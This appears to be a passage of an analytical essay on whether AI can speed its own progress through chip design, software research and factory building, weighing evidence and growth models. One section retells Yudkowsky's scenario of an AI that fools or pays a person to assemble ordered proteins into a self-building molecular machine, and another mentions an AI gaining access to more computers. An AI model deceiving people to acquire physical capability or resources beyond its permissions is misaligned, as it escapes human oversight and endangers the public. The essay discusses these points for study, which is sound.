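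Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used one-twentieth as many experience-gathering processes, had stopped training too soon and had tested on old chip technology. These are serious flaws in a test of a method meant to learn from practice. But Google did not release a version already trained on earlier chips until that year, and it has never published the TPU designs behind its main result. *Nature* attached a warning to Google's paper in 2023 and removed it in 2024 after an investigation.

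Google also gave figures for three TPU generations. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the first, 15 of the second and 25 of the third, with wiring 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than the engineers'. The method probably does help, since Google is unlikely to have kept using a tool that made its chips worse. But a few per cent less wire in some parts of a chip is a small gain next to the roughly 50% by which chips improve each year. And if a technique from the 1980s comes close to matching AlphaChip, most of the benefit comes from automating the job, which doesn't take much intelligence.

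### Better circuits

AI has a clearer record with small circuits, because a computer can check exactly whether a circuit gives the right answers and how much space it takes. In 2022 Nvidia described PrefixRL, a learning system that designs circuits for adding numbers. Its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than the one from leading commercial software and just as fast. Nvidia's H100, which trained many of the AI models of 2023 and 2024, contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. Chips with AI-designed circuits have therefore been training AI for years, with no visible jump in the pace of chip improvement.

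AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, came closer to a closed loop. In this system Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into a collection from which the models draw their next proposals. It works on any problem with an automatic test, and Google tried it on several layers of its own computing:

- It found a way to remove unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU.
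- It sped up one of the basic operations in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%.
- It improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power.

Genewein and colleagues include the circuit among examples of what AI can now do, but AlphaEvolve's developers reported that standard software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been no different. The 23% improvement to one operation cut training time by only 1% because that operation took up about a twentieth of the total. This is a real gain for the models that produced it, but it takes less than a day off a three-month training run. To get large gains this way, AlphaEvolve would have to find many such improvements across the whole system.

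### OpenAI's nine-month chip

The best example so far of AI helping to design a whole chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. TSMC makes the chip (Fortune, 2026). Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs finished models but isn't designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

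The nine months cover only part of the project. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI counts from the first circuit code, and the team had an architectural concept in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to the tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. The tape-out came in late 2025, and OpenAI plans to start installing the chips at the end of 2026. On that schedule, the project will take about two and a half years from the first hiring to the first installation, including roughly a year after the design was finished.

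It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), an essay on a personal site, draws on an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says that the models searched for better settings for components that engineers had already optimised, which made the components much smaller and saved weeks. Brockman had said in 2025 that he didn't think any of these improvements were beyond human designers, and that the experts often had the same idea on their list, but too far down to reach in time.

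If AI saved only weeks, it can't explain most of the difference between nine months and the usual 18 to 24. Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether the two companies had used AI extensively. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* credits OpenAI's models with only part of the speed and stresses Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. But Brockman was describing one use of AI. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) said that AI had also shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, but didn't say by how much.

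The gains in quality are easier to judge. At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI compared some of the AI's circuits with human versions. ServeTheHome lists a 56% improvement in one multiplication circuit and a 10% reduction in the size of the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic. That reduction means about 11% more matrix hardware fits in the same space.

The finished chip, Jalapeño, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's systems when running three public models at full capacity. OpenAI also published much larger ratios, up to 104, but those compare the systems at a response speed that Nvidia's can barely reach. When OpenAI let the Nvidia system draft several tokens at a time, a common shortcut that Jalapeño did not use, Jalapeño's lead on one model fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times.

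Even 1.5 is impressive for a company's first chip. But it doesn't measure what AI contributed, because people chose the architecture, the chip has a newer type of memory than its rivals, and its designers could tailor it to one kind of work. Nvidia's designers also use AI. Nobody has run a fair test, which would need two equally good teams with the same goal and the same factory, only one of them using AI.

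AI may have helped more after the chip was manufactured. For some of the heaviest operations in one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. That speedup was about as large as the chip's improvement in performance per watt over Nvidia's, and it didn't require manufacturing a new chip.

### Chips that AI designed almost alone

In a few projects, AI has done nearly all of the chip design. The earliest that led to a physical chip is probably Enlightenment-1, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy's program worked out the circuits of a complete processor in five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The chip, made with technology that was already about 15 years old, ran the Linux operating system and performed as well as the Intel 486SX, which came out in 1991.

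Two projects of 2026 aim much higher, but neither has reached a chip factory:

- **Redwood** is an AI chip for robots and other machines. Its maker, the startup Architect Labs, says that two people wrote the specification and that AI then designed and verified everything in under two weeks. It runs on an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose circuits engineers can reconnect by loading a file. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, finds the project useful to study but calls it "a prototype and a projection".
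- **Frostbite** is a general-purpose processor designed by AI agents. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple existing design in tests before manufacture, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 tasks that AI had not tuned.

Tests before manufacture rely on estimates of power and speed, and a specification written by two experts already contains many of the decisions that determine a chip's quality. Still, two weeks is a tiny fraction of the usual time. If Redwood works as well in silicon as Architect Labs expects, it will show that AI can do nearly all the work between a specification and a tape-out, at least for a fairly small chip.

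So far, there is no public case of AI beating engineers on a whole generation of chips, though it has beaten them on particular circuits and has probably improved some layouts. A large human team worked on the competitive chip that AI helped design, and the chip that AI designed alone performed like one from 1991.

Investors expect this to change soon. Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence in 2025, aiming to cut chip design from years to weeks and use the chips to train better AI designers. By January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. Another startup, Cognichip, says its software can do in days what now takes months, Tom's Hardware reports in *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Synopsys, an established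 supplier of design software, plans to make a set of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

A less obvious obstacle for these companies, according to Huxiu, is that chip companies keep their designs secret, along with the records of what went wrong. Language models learned to program from the enormous amount of code that people had put online. Some startups therefore sell practice environments in which a model can attempt design tasks and get a score. Others work inside chip companies and learn from the engineers there. If an AI could learn chip design mainly by practising against simulators, as AlphaZero learned chess, the secrecy would matter less. That should work for logic, which a computer can check, but less well for judging what customers will want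 to run in three years.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought separated the ways in which AI could speed up its own progress in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto wafers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. An explosion could run on the first loop alone, on the first two, or on all three. Going by the stages above, the waits between rounds are roughly these:

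| Loop | What AI improves | Wait before the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, training methods and data | Minutes for a change to scaffolding, weeks or months for a new large model |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, and the methods and machines for making chips | About a year after tape-out for a new design, several years if it needs new machines |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Two years or more for a new factory |

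A better chip also takes time to raise total computing power after production begins. A developer that finds software that does twice as much with the same computing power can install it on all its machines within days, but a new chip improves only the machines that contain it. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips equals two years of production and factories switch to a chip twice as good. After a year, total computing power will be only a third higher than if they had kept making the old chip.

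Chip designers can overlap generations, so that new chips arrive every year even if each takes two and a half years. OpenAI says that its second chip is "deep in development" and its third is taking shape, although it has yet to install the first. But a self-improvement loop works best when each generation can draw on results from the last, and the designers of the second chip had to make most of their decisions before they knew how the first would perform in daily use.

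How much these delays matter depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. If the substitution is easy, AI could improve its software enormously before the first chip it designed left the factory. If it's hard, the software loop soon has to wait for more computing power, and the speed of the two chip loops determines the speed of overall progress.

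### What design skill can't hurry

A factory for advanced chips costs $20 billion or more. John VerWey of Georgetown University found that between 1990 and 2020, the average one took about 680 days from the start of construction to the start of production. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years, from 2021 to late 2024.

Each factory also needs lithography machines. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second and direct with extremely smooth mirrors. Only ASML makes these machines. Each has about 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers, and ASML ships only a few dozen a year. A better design would still require new parts, and some suppliers would need new tools to make them.

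A new factory then has to learn to make chips that work. If fatal defects fall at random, the share of good chips, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 20% of such chips come out perfect. With 0.1 it is 45%, and with 0.05 it is 67%. (Makers build in spare parts so that they can sell many of the imperfect ones.) To bring defects down, engineers process wafers, find out what went wrong, adjust the machines and process more wafers. If a complete pass takes three months, they get four a year. AI could learn more from each pass and could test single steps separately, but it can't see the result of a pass before the wafers come out.

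Chips also need electricity. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, so a one-gigawatt site, which needs about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run at most 1.4 million of them, and fewer after powering cooling and networks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another report from Forethought, estimates that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, probably within a decade. Better chip design helps more with power than with factories, because a chip that does twice as much computation per watt doubles the computation an existing power station can support.

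Chip efficiency has a physical limit, though. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Other losses, in wires and in current that leaks through transistors, limit real chips long before they reach that minimum. Ho and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that chips of the present kind could reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple (4-bit) operations per joule. Jalapeño's specifications imply about 1.9 × 10¹³, so efficiency could improve about 250-fold, or eight doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take 16 years. If AI made the work ten times as fast, chips of this kind would be near their limit in under two years, and further improvement would require a different technology, such as circuits that avoid erasing information.

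### Ways around the factory

These obstacles hold back new factories more than existing ones. In the yield example, halving the defects from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimetre would produce 50% more good chips from the same machines. Factories could also switch from phone chips to AI chips, but only once.

Wafers also spend much of their time in a factory waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the time that a machine is busy. This ratio is 19 when machines are busy 95% of the time and 4 when they are busy 80% of the time. A factory that went from 95% to 80% could therefore cut waiting by nearly 80% and lose only about 16% of its output. Owners normally don't do this because the machines are so expensive. But a company in a hurry to test an AI's designs might pay for the lost output, and factories already rush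 some customers' wafers through for an extra fee.

Specialised chips offer another gain without new factories. A general-purpose chip uses space and energy to support many kinds of program. Designers have to give up some of that flexibility to make a chip better at one kind, and the extreme would be a chip with a single model's weights built into its circuits. Until now, specialising has rarely been profitable, because a design costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes so long that the software may have changed before the chip arrives. If AI made design cheap and quick, companies could afford a chip for each important model. But AI would also be changing the software faster, and a single new training method can make a very specialised chip useless.

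An AI could also avoid the wait for new chips to be manufactured by using FPGAs, as Redwood does. Their circuits can be changed as quickly as software, so an AI could redesign them many times a day. But FPGAs are less efficient than dedicated chips. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto found in 2007 that a circuit built from an FPGA's basic parts took up about 35 times as much space as the same circuit on a dedicated chip and used about 14 times as much power. Modern FPGAs contain ready-made arithmetic units that narrow the gap, but an AI would still have to find a very good circuit to make up for the rest. That circuit would be better still if it were made as an ordinary chip, so FPGAs are more useful for testing designs than for avoiding manufacture.

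Robots might speed up the rest of the physical work. They would help least inside chip factories, where machines already carry the wafers and a layer of material would take just as long to grow with robots as without them. They could help more with construction and the assembly of lithography machines, which still need many skilled people. Robots could work day and night, and developers could copy a skill to all of them at once. Forethought's researchers expect AI to bring large gains even before capable robots exist, by telling human workers what to do. That seems plausible for a building site where people lose days waiting for instructions or materials, but it would do less to speed up work that depends on concrete, which takes weeks to reach full strength.

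Yudkowsky has imagined an AI that needs no factories at all. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, he describes how it might get from the internet to machines of its own in about a week:

1. The AI works out how to predict the shape into which a chain of amino acids will fold.
2. It designs proteins that will assemble into a tiny machine.
3. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and deliver them by courier.
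4. Someone it has paid or fooled mixes the contents of the vials.
5. The result is a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound, and builds better ones, which can soon build almost anything, computers included.

Living cells show that molecular factories can exist and copy themselves, in some bacteria within 20 minutes. The first step in the story has also largely come true. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, learned to predict the shapes of most proteins in 2020, and researchers now design new proteins with similar tools. No molecular factories have followed, because the later steps also require knowing how thousands of molecules will move and react together. Scientists still depend on experiments to learn this, and the experiments often fail. In the story, an AI must get all of this right by calculation, nearly on the first try.

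An AI that built a molecular factory would make most of the delays in this comparison irrelevant, and nobody can rule that out. But the factory would still have to build something that computes better than silicon, on which engineers have spent about 60 years and trillions of dollars. The only molecular computers evolution has produced are brains, whose cells send at most a few hundred signals a second.

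## When self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls

If chip design took nothing but thought, faster chips would bring forward their own successors. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out where this could lead, in an argument that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose that AI systems take over the design work, that they run on the chips they design, and that each doubling takes two years of their own time. The first doubling then takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

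2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Ten doublings, enough to make the chips about a thousand times as fast, would be complete a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. Infinitely many would fit in before the year ended. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The growth rate rises with the quantity itself, so the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The equation is useful if it describes a long stretch of the growth before it stops applying.

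Yudkowsky made the same argument in a 1996 essay. The philosopher David Chalmers extended it to include rising intelligence in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If each generation of machines needs two years of its own time to design a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every limit within four years.

Whether self-improvement speeds up or stalls depends partly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in the designers' intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what they can design. If each gain were only half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence would never rise more than about 21% in total. Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. He notes that Alan Turing's mind differed only slightly from an average one, yet Turing helped to invent the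 computer and the average person invented nothing comparable. But others, such as Konrad Zuse in Germany, were building computers at about the same time, which weakens the example. One exceptional mind may have made less difference than the knowledge they all shared.

The two-year doubling time comes from a period when people designed the chips. Their brains never got faster, so Yudkowsky thinks the record understates what AI could do. But their computers did get faster, so the record already includes part of the feedback from better chips to chip design. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip also took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

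Solomonoff's argument still holds despite this. There were about 21 doublings over that period, so each needed roughly 15% more research than the last. If the designers' speed doubles each time while the work grows by 15%, each doubling takes about 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%. The series then adds up to 4.7 years instead of four.

### A wait that thinking can't shorten

Delay does much more damage to the argument. Factories still have to make the chips, and faster thought barely shortens that part. Suppose a 24-month cycle is half thinking and half manufacture, and each cycle doubles the speed of the designers:

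| Cycle | Thinking | Manufacture | Whole cycle | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months | 57 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 12 months | 13.5 months | 70.5 months |

No cycle takes less than 12 months. After four years, when Solomonoff's series reaches infinity, these chips have doubled in speed only twice. After ten years they have doubled eight times and are 256 times as fast, compared with 32 times if the designers had never sped up. The gain is large, but growth settles into an ordinary exponential at twice the old rate.

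Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proves a general version of this. He uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of the loop takes. Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many generation times add up to a finite total. If the *n*th cycle takes 2/*n* years, the generation times shrink towards zero, but a thousand cycles take 15 years, a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If it takes 2/*n*² years, all the cycles together take 3.3 years. Moravec had already noticed this difference in his version of the speed argument.

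Even with a fixed delay in each cycle, growth can be faster than exponential if each cycle multiplies ability by more than the last one did. A system that squared its ability every year, starting from 2, would reach 65,536 after four years. Its ability would never become infinite, but that might make little difference to people living through it.

Ord finds it more plausible that each cycle would bring a similar percentage gain. Progress would then start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the cycles, run for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and level off. He adds that AI research could become dangerous without the exotic mathematics. Research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

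Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit by treating improvements like infections. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each patient infects. For AI research, Burtsev defines it as

*R* = χ × *a* / σ

where *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and release, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, *R* is 1.5, and a small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next round. If σ rises to 2, *R* falls to 0.75 and the effect of the gain dies away.

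In this model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing *R*. With an *R* of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers work on it. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that gains are compounding, and gains that have just begun to compound may look like ordinary progress.

### Returns on software research

Software needs no factory, so the question there is mainly whether AI's growing research ability can keep up with the growing difficulty of the research. Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

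growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is the level of the software, *L* the amount of research labour, and *c* a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers progress less than twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

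*L* depends on hiring when humans do the research, but on the software once AI does all of it. If a new version runs on half as many chips, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. When *L* is proportional to *S*, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of the software raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes about 11% more time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes 3.7 years in the accelerating case, 5 years at a constant pace and 8.3 years in the slowing case. If these patterns continued indefinitely, the accelerating doublings would all fit within about seven and a half years, while the total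 time for the slowing ones would grow without limit.

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The two examples have returns of 1.2 and 0.8, one above and one below the threshold of 1.

### How good the estimates are

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the current estimates. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The main estimates, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes returns below 1, which would mean a slowdown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software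 Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. If this pattern continued without limit, software would double infinitely many times within the next two months, so the equation must stop being realistic before then.

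A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. This is strange, because Jones's model normally assumes that extra researchers get in each other's way, which keeps λ at 1 or below. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β would lengthen the 17 months to about 23. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so the ratio alone isn't enough to forecast a date.

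The example also leaves out training time. Its third doubling takes 2.6 months, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to finish training sooner. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much either would help.

Like the estimates of software progress, these estimates may be too high because they count gains from buying more chips as gains from research. Most also leave out improvements to post-training and to the programs around a model, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure labour by counting people who have published papers, and the result could be distorted if that count misses researchers in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also track how much compute it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory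 can run depends on how much compute it takes to use a model.

Cunningham and colleagues count compute for experiments as part of research effort. With effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripling each year, they get a return of exactly 1. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return would be 2.1. The evidence favours acceleration after full automation, but a slowdown is still plausible.

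### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky compared the possible outcomes of AI self-improvement to those in a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one. He uses *k* as a metaphor for what an AI gets back from using its thinking to improve itself.

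**The fizzle** is the case where *k* is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more work for each further step, so returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that spent 1,000 units of work on itself would gain about 10 (using base-2 logarithms). Adding those 10 units to its effort would raise the gain only from 9.97 to 9.98, and reinvesting would soon add almost nothing. This is harsher than λ below β in Jones's equation, where progress slows but continues indefinitely.

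**The combustion** is the case where *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would do a small part of the world's thinking at first, and growth would speed up gradually as its share increased. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

In **the explosion**, *k* is well above 1 and the returns are immediate. Yudkowsky considers this the most likely outcome, partly because of his reading of human evolution. An AI would begin with improvements that need no new factories, such as rewriting its code or getting access to more computers.

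The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows why timing matters as much as *k*. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of other atoms, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, changes to code resemble the prompt neutrons and new chips resemble the late ones. If a self-improvement loop needs both to get *k* above 1, its speed will be limited by how quickly new chips arrive.

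Fermi could stop the nuclear chain reaction safely because he had already calculated when it would begin. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make the same calculation for AI self-improvement.

### Why a speed-up may not last

The returns to AI research could change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of its own development more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total compute needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Self-improvement may look self-sustaining while the first process is improving, but it then stalls until AI can improve the second.

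Burtsev gets a similar result for a research method that can raise ability only up to a limit. As ability approaches that limit, progress gets harder without bound, so *R* must fall below 1 unless someone finds a better method. The spurt could also be confined to certain skills. AI might get rapidly better at optimising code, where a computer can check the results, without getting much better at the work that makes up most of the economy.

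These possibilities make it hard to tell from a few months of data what will happen next. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In many models this would be the start of hyperbolic growth, but Ord points out that if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure never becomes infinite. He argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion. Returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, and it also helps to know whether the returns are rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink.

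### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the case for a long-lasting explosion is weak. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth far beyond human ability needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence* (2014), don't provide it. His main reasons for doubt are these:

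- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A process with many parts can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part.
- Chips are approaching physical limits.
- Performance tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought roughly steady gains.

Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect friction to turn the curve into an S well before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows where it will bend.

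The first objection is correct, but β already accounts for it. Chips, Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find, also provide the best reply. Research on chips grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That is a return of about 5, far above the threshold. As Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's figures measure research by spending, which includes equipment, so the return on labour alone must be lower. But ideas can get much harder to find and still come faster if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

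The objection about performance depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord adds that taking the logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

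Thorstad's point is stronger for measures that have an upper limit. If an AI's average time between mistakes rose to infinity, its share of correct answers would rise only to 100%. A farmer who wants to know next week's weather benefits from extra days of reliable forecast, not from the logarithm of some measure. An explosion in efficiency could therefore bring fairly modest improvements in some of the things people care about.

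Physical limits rule out endless growth, but a shorter burst could still matter a great deal. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software needs only about 8.5 doublings, a 360-fold improvement, to reach ten times its original pace. Thorstad's objections are strong against the idea that AI must keep improving rapidly until it reaches some ultimate intelligence, but much weaker against a few years of very fast progress, which is all that many later writers predict.

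### Loops that feed each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) deals most directly with Thorstad's remaining objection, which is about bottlenecks. Its model divides research into sectors, such as software and hardware, and progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

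Two loops can succeed together even when each would fail alone, as the invented numbers in the table illustrate. Each number is the percentage by which a 1% rise in one kind of technology speeds up further improvements in each kind.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| On the pace of software improvement | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| On the pace of chip improvement | 0.4% | 0.7% |

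To keep growing at the same percentage rate, a technology that is 1% better has to improve 1% faster. When only software gets 1% better, it improves just 0.8% faster, and the figure for chips is 0.7%, so either would slow down if the other stopped improving. But if both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates. In the general model, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects is above 1. Burtsev applies the same mathematics to companies. A group of laboratories that learn from one another could pass the threshold together even if none of them could do it alone.

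In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. For example, if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could become at most ten times as fast, but that limit would double every year if their share of the work halved every year. The result depends on how long it takes to automate the last human tasks, and Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on that.

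Evidence for the economic loop is weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But the loop already works for individual AI companies, which can buy more chips when better models attract customers and investors.

The six-year figure is harder to accept. Ord's theorem rules out a true singularity in any loop with a minimum generation time, and any loop that includes chip factories has one. A growth model in which progress feeds back without delay can still show which combinations of loops would accelerate, but its predicted dates will tend to be too early.

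### What human history can supply

Human population growth is a real case of a loop that accelerated for a very long time. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. He proposed that more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This is Jones's equation with *L* tied to *S*. If population kept pace with technology, Kremer's pattern implies that λ − β was about 1, compared with 0.39 in the example from Chan and colleagues.

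But hyperbolic trends can end abruptly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to past population figures, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, mostly because people chose to have fewer children, and the population on that date was a little over eight billion.

Other parts of the record suggest a return below the threshold. In the comparison of fishing gear in Oceania, Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tool. The number of people doubled about eight times while the number of kinds of tool doubled about two and a half times, which gives a return of about 0.3. But the number of kinds of tool is a poor measure of how good the tools are. One reading of human culture is far above the threshold and another is far below it, so we can't take a value of λ or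 β for AI software from the record. The record does show that both depend heavily on what one counts as progress.

Genetic evolution is more informative about the upper limit of intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of what OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is rated for, so human-level thinking must be possible with very little power. But brains don't show how much further intelligence could go, or how hard it would be for engineers to get there.

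The biological model is least useful for estimating generation time. A human generation was roughly 20 years because that is how long it took to raise a child, which has no bearing on how long a training run or a new chip takes. Developers can measure those times directly, and Ord suggests that governments require the leading laboratories to report them.
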